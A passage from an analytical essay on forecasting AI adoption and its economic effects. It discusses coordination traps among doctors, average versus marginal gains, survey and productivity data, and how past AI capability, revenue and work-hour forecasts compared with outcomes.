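where b is the private benefit, c is the cost in effort and disruption, and rejecting the tool pays zero. Φ is the benefit to the whole system, which is close to zero until enough doctors have reorganized and then rises steeply. The fraction α is the part of it that reaches the individual doctor.

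Suppose that partial adoption brings a doctor $30 a week of benefit at a cost of $10, and genuine adoption brings $20 at a cost of $50, plus $80 if everyone reorganizes. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

| | If no colleagues reorganize | If all colleagues reorganize |
|---|---|---|
| Partial adoption | $20 | $20 |
| Genuine adoption | −$30 | $50 |

No doctor wants to reorganize first, because that means losing $50 a week compared with partial adoption. If everyone has already reorganized, no doctor wants to go back. Both situations are stable, and a clinic that starts with few reorganizers drifts towards partial adoption. It moves towards full reorganization only once the doctor's share of the system benefit reaches $50.

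Adoption also depends on whether doctors trust the hospital to share the gains. If they expect it to pass on only half as much, $40 a week, genuine adoption pays $10 even when everyone does it. Partial adoption is then the better choice whatever their colleagues do. Ercole argues that hospitals find it hard to promise convincingly that they will share the gains rather than fill doctors' schedules.

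In the model, a pilot that doesn't last can still make the next attempt easier, because the cost of reorganizing falls permanently if enough doctors reorganize for a while. A forecaster who gives failed pilots no weight could miss this effect, though it applies only to pilots that got past the threshold.

Ercole's paper is theoretical, so it shows that the trap is possible but not how many hospitals are in it. It also assumes that partial adopters receive none of the system benefit. In a real clinic they would probably get some of it, such as shorter waiting lists, and have even less reason to reorganize, so the trap might be harder to escape in practice.

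The model explains how a forecast can be right about adoption but badly wrong about savings, even when the technology performs as expected. Forecasters can reasonably count partial adopters as adopters, but they are mistaken if they assume each one gains as much as a full adopter.

### Where the comparison with health records fails

Adjerid (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 2*, asks whether research on EHRs has already answered most questions about AI in health care. Adjerid expects some lessons to carry over, namely that clinicians must use AI effectively, incentives must line up, and hospitals must rework their processes. But AI differs from EHRs in ways that affect both adoption and savings.

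The largest difference is probably that EHRs took time from doctors, mostly to benefit other people, and so needed a subsidy. An AI scribe gives the doctor time back at once. In Ercole's terms, partial adoption of a scribe is worthwhile even if nobody else uses one, while for many doctors an EHR was not worthwhile until HITECH. A forecaster who assumed AI scribes would spread as slowly as EHRs did before 2009 would probably underestimate their adoption.

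Hospitals bought EHRs to replace paper, but they can add AI to a system they already have. Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% used tools from their EHR vendor. Using those tools avoids adding a new supplier and much of the work of connecting the software.

AI also creates a difficulty that EHRs mostly did not. Adjerid notes that EHRs largely gave fixed answers, such as a warning that two drugs interact, while AI gives probable ones, sometimes about diagnosis, which doctors regard as their own work. Someone has to check those answers, and doctors may reject them. If checking a note takes nearly as long as writing it, the doctor becomes ambivalent again. This could make forecasts too high for AI that advises on treatment, even if they are too low for AI that handles paperwork.

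Adjerid also raises the possibility that AI, unlike EHRs, will replace some staff and let new, leaner companies compete with hospitals. If that happened, friction inside existing hospitals would matter much less, because patients could go elsewhere. Alternatively, large hospitals could use their data to keep newcomers out.

How providers are paid has changed much less. A doctor who saves an hour a day on notes can go home earlier or see more patients, and under fee-for-service payment, seeing more patients raises spending. ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) also reports researchers' concern that hospitals have adopted AI tools faster than anyone has tested whether they improve patients' health. The history of EHRs is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will spread through hospitals, but a much better guide to how little money the saved time may save.

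## Turning adoption into economic impact

A forecaster who knows how many people will use AI still has to estimate what their use is worth. A common shortcut is to multiply the gain measured among early users by the total number of expected adopters. RAND's savings estimate for electronic health records had a similar flaw, because it relied on hospitals and practices where the technology had worked.

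### Average and marginal gains

The average gain is the total gain divided by the number of adopters. The marginal gain is what the next adopter or group of adopters adds to the total. Suppose an AI tool spreads through a workforce of 1 million people, and each new group of 100,000 has less use for it than the one before.

| Workers using the tool | Hours the newest 100,000 save per person each week | Average hours saved per user | Total hours saved each week |
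|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 200,000 | 3 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 300,000 | 2 | 3.3 | 1,000,000 |
| 400,000 | 1 | 2.75 | 1,100,000 |

A forecaster who correctly predicts that 400,000 people will adopt, but assumes they will save as much time on average as the first 100,000 users, will forecast savings of 2 million hours a week. The true figure is 1.1 million, so the forecast is 82% too high.

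Measuring the average again later can still overestimate how much time new users will save. At 400,000 users, the average is 2.75 hours saved per user, which would predict 275,000 more hours saved by the next 100,000 people. If the pattern continues, they will save fewer than 100,000 hours.

The table also suggests that losing ambivalent users reduces impact less than it reduces adoption. If the last 100,000 people never take up the tool, adoption is 25% below the forecast, but the hours saved fall by only 9%. The large error in estimated hours saved comes from assuming that each of these people would have saved 5 hours.

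The first companies to adopt AI seem to be unusual. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the earliest adopters of ChatGPT among US public companies were larger and more highly valued than average, and relied more on intangible assets such as software and know-how. Research subjects may be unusual too. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, found that generative AI had modest effects in labour force surveys and administrative data compared with its effects in experiments and studies of online freelancers.

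### Non-users who would gain a lot

Late adopters don't always gain least, because people can stay away from a useful technology when it is hard to get. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri 2009, published in *Econometrica* in 2011) found this among maize farmers in Kenya. Hybrid seed, sometimes combined with fertilizer, had raised yields and profits by 40% to 100% in field trials, yet many farmers did not plant it, and the share who did was no longer rising.

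Using surveys of the same households from 1996 to 2004, Suri estimated how much each farmer would gain from hybrid maize, including those who weren't growing it. The farmers fell into three groups:

| Farmers | Estimated return to hybrid maize | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A small group, far from seed and fertilizer suppliers | About 150% | Did not plant it |
| A larger group | Lower, but still high | Planted it in every period |
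| Marginal farmers | About zero, after costs | Switched in and out |

The 150% is a gross return, which leaves out the cost of reaching a supplier. In the threshold model's terms, these farmers had a high v but an even higher h, so their net benefit was negative. The government fixed the seed's price nationwide, so a forecaster who looked only at that price would have missed the cost of reaching a supplier. Ignorance is unlikely to explain why these farmers didn't plant hybrid maize, since about 90% of households had planted it at some point.

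Simpler methods gave very different estimates from the same data. Comparing farmers who planted hybrid seed with those who didn't gave estimated returns of 50% to 100%. Comparing each household with itself over time gave roughly zero, probably because that comparison depends on the farmers who switched, who were the marginal ones. Using differences in access to supplies gave 150% to 200%. Each estimate may have been reasonable for some farmers but badly wrong for the rest.

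The 150% figure is the least certain because nobody observed what those farmers would have harvested with hybrid seed, so it depends on the assumptions in Suri's model. The evidence that returns varied was also strongest after leaving out two districts with high adult mortality. But if the figure is roughly right, better access to suppliers would have raised output much more than persuading marginal farmers to plant hybrid every year.

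There is some evidence of larger gains for late adopters of AI too. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) classed firms as early adopters if they recruited AI specialists in 2016 or 2017. The productivity benefit of combining AI skills with a field that was ready for AI was several times larger for late adopters, and statistically significant only for them. AI skills on their own had a negative association with late adopters' productivity, so waiting seems to have helped only where the field was ready. These firms adopted AI before generative AI, which requires far fewer specialists.

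Before estimating how much future adopters will gain from AI, a forecaster should therefore find out why they haven't adopted it yet. A restaurant that has no use for a chatbot resembles Suri's marginal farmers. A law firm whose clients' contracts forbid AI resembles the farmers far from a supplier, and might gain more than today's users if the contracts changed. A forecast that applies early users' average gain to both will be too high for the restaurant and may be too low for the law firm.

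### Adoption assumptions in the big projections

Projections of AI's effect on the economy differ widely, partly because they treat adoption differently. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in US labour productivity (output per hour of work) for ten years once adoption is widespread. Slow adoption would therefore delay the gain without proving the estimate wrong.

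McKinsey estimated in 2023 that 63 uses of generative AI could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The same report separately estimated that the technology could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040, depending on how fast firms adopted it and what workers did with the time it saved.

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) built in a specific adoption rate. The calculation multiplies the share of work tasks that AI could affect (about 20%), the share of those that firms would find it profitable to automate within ten years (23%), and the average cost saving on each task (14.4%):

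$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

That is a rise of 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI from the chatbots most firms now use. With 50% instead, the gain would be about 1.4%. Acemoglu also lowered the estimate to about 0.53%, because the experiments behind the cost savings had covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and the remaining tasks would be harder. This corrects for the difference between average and marginal gains.

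Other economists have used much the same method and reached much larger figures. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Aghion and Bunel of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. The bottom of that range matches Acemoglu's result, and the top is nearly 18 times as large. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combined Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. It put the gain in productivity and GDP at 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. That forecast depends on whether AI spreads as fast as those technologies did, as well as on its estimates of what AI can do.

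### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave two forecasts of annual US GDP growth, one of what they actually expected and one assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

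| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Every group expected near-term growth to stay close to its 2.4% average over the five years to 2025. Yet the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14% for rapid progress. Economists expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in 2025–2029, compared with a Congressional Budget Office projection of about 0.8%.

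The adoption assumption in these forecasts is hard to find because respondents never had to state one. The scenarios described what AI would be able to do, and the researchers told respondents to consider that regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting AI into existing systems could delay its use. Economists' most common reason for expecting so little extra growth was slow and uneven diffusion. Many pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and personal computers raised productivity.

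Someone who thinks AI will be very useful but slow to spread could therefore give the same 2.5% as someone who thinks it will spread quickly but have little effect. If growth turns out to be 4%, we won't be able to tell from the answers which part of the forecast was wrong. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. A future survey could help separate expected adoption from expected effect by also asking what share of firms or work hours each respondent expects AI to reach.

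### What firms have reported so far

Most executives had seen no effect from AI on productivity by the end of 2025. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms use AI, but about 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The average executive used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, or 2.25% in the US. They also expected it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

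Hardly any of that expected 1.4% productivity gain can come from new adopters. Executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, and those extra 6% of firms would each have to raise productivity by about 23% to produce the whole gain. The forecast must therefore depend almost entirely on larger gains at firms that already use AI, so it could be much too high even if every firm that plans to adopt AI does so.

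Baslandze and colleagues asked almost 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives similar questions in late 2025 and early 2026. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and they also calculated an implied productivity gain from each firm's estimates of AI's effect on its revenue and employment. For example, a firm that credited AI with 0.5% more revenue and 0.1% fewer staff would have an implied gain of 0.6%.

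| Average across all firms | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms investing in AI | 59% | 85% |
| Gain in output per worker that executives reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by their revenue and employment answers | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The executives' direct estimate for 2025 was three times what their own revenue and employment figures implied. The numbers are less precise than their decimals make them look, because respondents chose from ranges and the researchers counted "1 to 5%" as 3%. But the gap remained when the researchers used the bottom or the top of each range.

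A few firms account for most of the gain, and the median firm reported none in 2025 on either measure. This is compatible with the results from Yotzov and colleagues, because if 11% of firms gained 5% each and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.55%. A forecaster who treats 0.6% as the typical firm's gain would get the total right but be wrong about most firms.

Firms that had invested in AI did better, with implied gains of 0.8% to 1.5% in 2025, depending on the sector. For 2026, firms that had invested or planned to invest expected gains ranging from 1.8% in manufacturing and construction to 3.3% in finance. They were predicting that the gain per investing firm would roughly double as many smaller, more hesitant firms began investing. That is possible if the earlier adopters improve quickly, but falling marginal gains would have the opposite effect.

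### How much time workers save

Workers report time savings larger than the gains in revenue. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, is based on the Real-Time Population Survey, in which employed people who used generative AI for work in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The series counts zero hours saved for everyone else and divides the total by all hours worked.

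On this measure, generative AI saved 1.6% of work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026. For a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 52 minutes per worker.

In late 2025, AI saved 2.0% of all work hours, and 35% of workers had used it for work in the past week. If those users worked about as long as other people, they saved an average of about 5.7% of their hours, or roughly 2.3 hours in a 40-hour week. A forecaster who applied 5.7% to the whole workforce would assume that the other 65% would benefit just as much, although many of them had had free access to a chatbot for years.

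As with doctors who spend less time on notes, saved hours add to measured output only if people use them for valuable work, but the survey counts them either way. Respondents also have to estimate the hours saved, since few people know how long last week's work would have taken without AI.

If all the extra time saved between early 2025 and early 2026 had gone into equally valuable work, it would have raised output per hour by about half a percentage point. That would be easy to miss in the national statistics.

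### The national productivity figures

US productivity growth has been strong. Output per hour rose 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the latest quarter's growth at an annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow if that pace lasted a year. Productivity rose about 0.9% in the quarter itself. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3%.

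Causes other than AI probably explain most of the recent pickup in US productivity growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to higher investment and to firms working their equipment and staff harder. Some of that investment may be in AI, but growth from building data centres is different from growth from using chatbots well.

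The clearest sign of a large effect is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker there rose 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy.

That figure is a poor guide to other industries. The sector's productivity had already grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so more than half of the 13.7% was in line with its trend. The sector also contains data centres, which sell computing to AI users, so some of its growth may come from supplying AI instead of using it. It employs only 1.8% of American workers, and a forecaster who applied its gains to shops and hospitals would be generalising from early users to the whole economy.

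### Overestimated gains or a slow start

The two main explanations for why expectations are so far ahead of results are that people overestimated what AI does for a typical firm, or that the gains are real but delayed while firms reorganize. Such a delay can produce what the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips or stalls before it rises.

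A hypothetical firm has 100 staff and sells $10 million of services a year. In the first year after buying AI, five people stop serving customers to redesign the firm's workflows, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Measured productivity drops by 5%, although the firm has built something valuable that doesn't appear in its sales. The next year everyone is back at work and the new process raises sales to $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by nearly 14%, although the new process is only 8% more productive than the original. A forecast based on the first year would be far too low, and one based on growth in the second would be too high.

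Baslandze and colleagues suggest that AI may improve work first and bring in revenue later, and the finance chiefs' answers fit a delay of about a year. In all four sectors the study examined, the gain that executives reported for 2025 was about the same as the gain implied by their revenue and employment expectations for 2026. These executives have been good at forecasting their firms' total sales a year ahead, but AI's share of sales is much harder to judge.

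A J-curve also requires firms to be reorganizing, and most weren't. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's supplementary questions from late 2025 and early 2026, 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business to use it. Another 15% had trained existing staff, and 15% had built new workflows. The firms that changed nothing had made no hidden investment that would hold down their measured productivity. Their gains may come much later, if they ever reorganize, or may stay small because they have little use for AI beyond drafting emails.

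Both explanations are probably partly right. The evidence against large immediate gains at typical firms is good, since surveys of executives and the national statistics agree. The evidence on later gains is weak because so few firms have made the changes that might produce them. Carollo and colleagues think that large and lasting productivity effects are likely, even though the effects they have found so far are small. The gains that firms have measured are a better starting point than experimental results for a forecast one or two years ahead, but gains ten years from now could be larger than today's.

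Better data could separate the explanations:

| Comparison | If people overestimated the gains | If the gains are delayed |
|---|---|---|
| The same firms' implied gains in 2025 and 2026 | Stay near 0.6% | Rise towards the expected 1.8% |
| Firms that built new workflows and similar firms that changed nothing | Much the same gains, even after several years | Firms with new workflows may do worse at first, then better |
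| AI-using firms one, two and three years after adoption | Gains stay small | Gains grow with time |

The simplest of these is to ask the same finance chiefs what happened in 2026. If they report an implied gain near 0.6% and postpone the gains they hoped for to 2027, the delay will look more like wishful thinking. One year wouldn't be conclusive, because reorganization could easily take longer.

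The other comparisons need records that link each firm's AI use to its output over several years. *How Organizations Use AI* recommends connecting usage data from AI products to measures of output and organizational change. The Census Bureau already asks firms about AI use, so it could link their answers to their later revenue and payroll. Researchers would also have to compare early and late adopters the same number of years after adoption. Otherwise, a fall in the average gain could mean that late adopters benefit less or that they have had less time to learn.

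Measuring the gain for marginal adopters is harder. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) tests a method on simulated data, so its figures illustrate the method and are not evidence of AI's actual effects. It sorts firms into five groups by how exposed their work is to AI, then divides the difference in productivity between neighbouring groups by the difference in adoption. Adoption was 32% in the least exposed group and 49% in the next, where productivity was 1.35% higher. Dividing 1.35% by the difference in adoption (17.5 points before rounding) gives a gain of about 7.7% for each extra adopter.

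The method worked poorly among the most exposed firms. Adoption differed by only 6.5 percentage points between the top two groups, so small errors in measured productivity produced large errors in the estimated gain. Real data would have the same problem wherever nearly all or hardly any firms have adopted AI. A company rolling out AI could get a more reliable estimate by choosing at random which teams receive it first and comparing their output with that of the teams still waiting.

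## Checking the record: AI forecasts that were too low

Forecasts in the earlier cases were mostly too high, but recent AI forecasts have more often been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but were still too low, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. It would have worked well to assume that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

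If every kind of AI forecast tended to be too low, readers should usually revise adoption forecasts upwards, and lowering them to account for ambivalent users would make them worse.

### Who was too low, and by how much

Several of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, and people working in the AI industry and on policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

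The table gives the main misses. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Quantity | Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average for every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
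| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% in 2025 | Most of the panel | 5.7% |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid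 flow.

The panel also underestimated the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

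Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated progress as a straight line when it was closer to steady doubling. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line gives 8% after two more years, while doubling gives 16%.

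Forecasters did better on capabilities in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most other tests, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

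Todd's misses are also less independent than they look in a table. Test scores, task lengths and revenue all rise when models improve faster than expected, so one surprise could explain most of the misses.

### Revenue

Forecasts of 2025 revenue were also too low. In December 2024 Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion a year later. The actual figure was $30.5 billion. She had started from a 2024 figure of $4.5 billion, which the survey's organizers supplied, and expected it to grow about 3.8 times. A friend later told her that the 2024 figure was probably nearer $6.4 billion. If so, her growth rate would have given about $24 billion, and roughly half of her error came from the starting figure.

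Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with an 80% chance of less than $300 billion. Todd's was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. Anthropic's latest results suggest he is right to worry. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026), the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarterly growth fell to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter.

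Forecasting another quarter of 144% growth would have given about $28 billion, which was 66% too high. If Anthropic and OpenAI together had $100 billion of annualised revenue in July and both grew at 47% a quarter, they would have about $190 billion by December. That would be far above Cotra's median but below Todd's, although the three forecasts don't cover exactly the same companies.

Rising revenue is weak evidence about ambivalent users because a few heavy users can produce most of it. Among Ramp's customers, 1% account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose 1,000 firms spend $10 million a year on AI, and ten of them spend $8 million of that. If those ten double their spending, the total rises by 80% with no new adopters. Getting the same $8 million from firms like the other 990, which spend about $2,000 each, would take nearly 4,000 new customers.

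Revenue depends on the people with the most to gain, who by definition are not ambivalent. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate revenue while greatly overestimating the number of firms that adopt AI.

### A close look at one adoption forecast

The share of work hours assisted by generative AI is a better test because it measures use. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market question, gives the median LEAP expert's forecasts as 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The LEAP question resolves based on the St. Louis Fed's study or a similar one.

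The measure is approximate because workers report their time in ranges. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers who used generative AI in the past week how long they spent using it. From the answers, they calculate a lower and an upper bound for the whole workforce, then take the midpoint. For November 2024 the bounds were 1.6% and 6.6%, so the published 4.1% could be wrong by up to 2.5 points in either direction.

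The 2025 outcome was 5.7%, 1.7 points above the forecast, and Todd counts this as a case of forecasters expecting too little. But the researchers had shown LEAP's experts a 2024 baseline of 2%, from an earlier version of the St. Louis Fed study. The revised figure for the same period is 4.1%, so the experts predicted growth from a starting point that was too low.

| | Late 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
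| What the panel saw and forecast | 2% | 4% | 2 times |
| What the revised study found | 4.1% | 5.7% | 1.4 times |

The panel's forecast of the level was too low, but its forecast of growth was too high. It expected AI-assisted hours to double, and they rose by about 40%. If the panel had doubled the revised baseline, it would have forecast 8.2%, which is 2.5 points too high. Growth is probably the fairer test, because the uncertainty about the level is larger than the forecast error, and a bias in how people report their hours should affect each year about equally.

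The later forecasts have not come due, but recent data give some idea of whether they are on track. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of hours assisted at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The next table projects the growth of the 18 months since late 2024 forward in two ways. The straight line adds 2.2 points every 18 months, and the compound version multiplies the share by about 1.5 over the same period.

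| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.5% | 12.9% |
| Compound growth | 9.7% | 22.9% |
| Median LEAP expert | 8% | 18% |

The 2027 forecast looks slightly low on either assumption, and the 2030 forecast falls between the values they imply. Todd forecast 12% by 2027, which would require much faster growth than in the past 18 months. The median member of the public expected 10% in 2030, which now looks too low unless growth slows sharply.

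A slowdown is possible. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same survey, gives 5.3% of work hours in August 2026. This counts hours "spent using" generative AI, which may not be the same measure as hours assisted. Workers saved 2.1% of hours, compared with 2.2% in the second quarter, and that figure should have dropped more if use had fallen by a sixth. But if the two figures for use are comparable, the share rose by only 1.2 points in 21 months. At that pace it would be about 6% at the end of 2027, and the panel's 8% would be too high.

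The experts' 2025 forecast could still turn out too high or too low, even though researchers measure the figure every quarter. Traders on the prediction market seem about as unsure. They gave a 14% chance that the 2027 figure would be under 5%, a 38% chance that it would be 5–10%, and most of the remaining probability to higher figures. The market had little trading, so those odds may reflect only a few people's opinions.

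### Users and firms

None of the forecasts above is about how many people use AI, though that number has grown quickly. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* puts the share of American adults under 65 who used generative AI at 45% in August 2024, and Harvard's tracker puts it at 60.8% two years later.

Without a published forecast to score, the nearest test is a simple extrapolation. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31.0% in November 2024 to 40.7% in November 2025. Another nine months at that rate would have taken it to 48% in August 2026, more than seven points above the tracker's figure of 40.5%.

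One reading in August, when many people are on holiday, doesn't prove that growth has stopped. The figure may be a dip, since weekly use reached 39.2% in the second quarter and adoption at work is about 44% in the tracker's comparison with personal computers. It could also be an early sign that most keen workers have already started using AI.

Data on who uses AI within each occupation suggest that many workers are close to the threshold for adopting it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do. People doing nearly the same work are making different choices. Some non-users may face rules that others don't, but if the work is the same and chatbots are free, many of them probably expect a net benefit close to zero.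 They could start quickly if a better product appeared, or they could remain non-users for years.

The only forecasts of firms' AI adoption that can be checked against many past results are the six-month expectations firms give the Census Bureau. Those were too high in 2023 and slightly too low in 2026. Six months is too short to test a forecast of how many hesitant firms will ever adopt AI.

### Why a careful forecast can run low

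A forecaster can also get a low number from a standard method, without being pessimistic. The Bass curve needs a ceiling, and estimating it from the first few years of adoption is unreliable. Consider two hypothetical technologies:

- The first will eventually reach 80% of firms. Its coefficient of innovation (p) is 0.01 and its coefficient of imitation (q) is 0.5.
- The second will reach only 40%, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.51.

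| Year | Adoption, ceiling of 80% | Adoption, ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 33.7% |

After four years, the two curves are only about 0.14 percentage points apart, slightly less than the standard error for a random sample of 20,000 firms. The forecaster can't tell from the data which ceiling is right, so the fitted ceiling depends mostly on chance. One slow year, perhaps because of a recession, bends the data the same way a low ceiling would.

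A fast year bends them the other way, but *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found that such errors don't cancel out. The fitted ceiling tends to be close to the last observed level of adoption, and it rises as more years of data come in. A forecaster who refits the curve every year may therefore keep finding that the technology is about to level off.

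The product may also change while the forecast assumes it won't. Cotra registered her FrontierMath prediction when the best score was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24%. Anyone who surveyed firms that month about whether AI was good enough for their work would have been asking about models that were about to become obsolete.

Price changes also affect forecasts, but the size of the effect depends on whether the forecast is of tokens or revenue. At the elasticity estimated from OpenRouter data, a forecaster who did not anticipate a price cut as deep as OpenAI's 80% cut in July 2026 would be far too low on tokens but only slightly too low on revenue. Better models and new uses have therefore contributed more to the rise in revenue since 2024 than cheaper tokens have.

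This kind of error is larger when many people are ambivalent. In the first section's population A, for example, one unforeseen improvement more than doubled adoption. Having many ambivalent users is a reason to widen a forecast's range, but lowering the forecast requires further evidence, such as a cost the forecaster left out.

Forecasters have also been learning from their errors. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP members who answered both times raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. Superforecasters, who had underestimated progress the most, raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did, while the public barely changed theirs. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected his two mistakes. Someone who adds 50% to a 2026 forecast because 2025 forecasts were too low may be repeating a correction the forecaster has already made.

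### Which forecasts have come due

Sorting the forecasts by what they predicted shows that the errors on the low side are mostly in capability and revenue.

| Quantity | What forecasters expected | How it compares with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores and task lengths for 2025 and 2026 | Mixed for 2025, far too low for 2026 |
| Revenue | Three forecasts for 2025 and 2026 | Too low, by 42–44% in the two cases where the date has passed |
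| Number of users | No published forecast to score | Unknown; extending the 2025 trend gave too many workers |
| Share of firms | Firms' own six-month expectations | Too high in 2023, slightly too low in 2026 |
| Depth of use | 4% of work hours in 2025 | Too low in level, too high in growth |
| Economic effect | No large change in GDP or employment by late 2026 | About right |

The bottom half of the table rests on very little evidence. Only one forecast of depth has come due, and it supports opposite conclusions depending on the baseline. The forecast of a small economic effect was easy to get right over 18 months, and most projections of large productivity gains cover ten years or more. Many of LEAP's adoption forecasts are for 2030, including 15% of adults using AI daily for companionship and self-driving cars providing 20% of US ride-hailing trips. In Forecasting Research Institute's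 *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 there will have been three companies worth at least $10 billion with no more than five full-time employees each.

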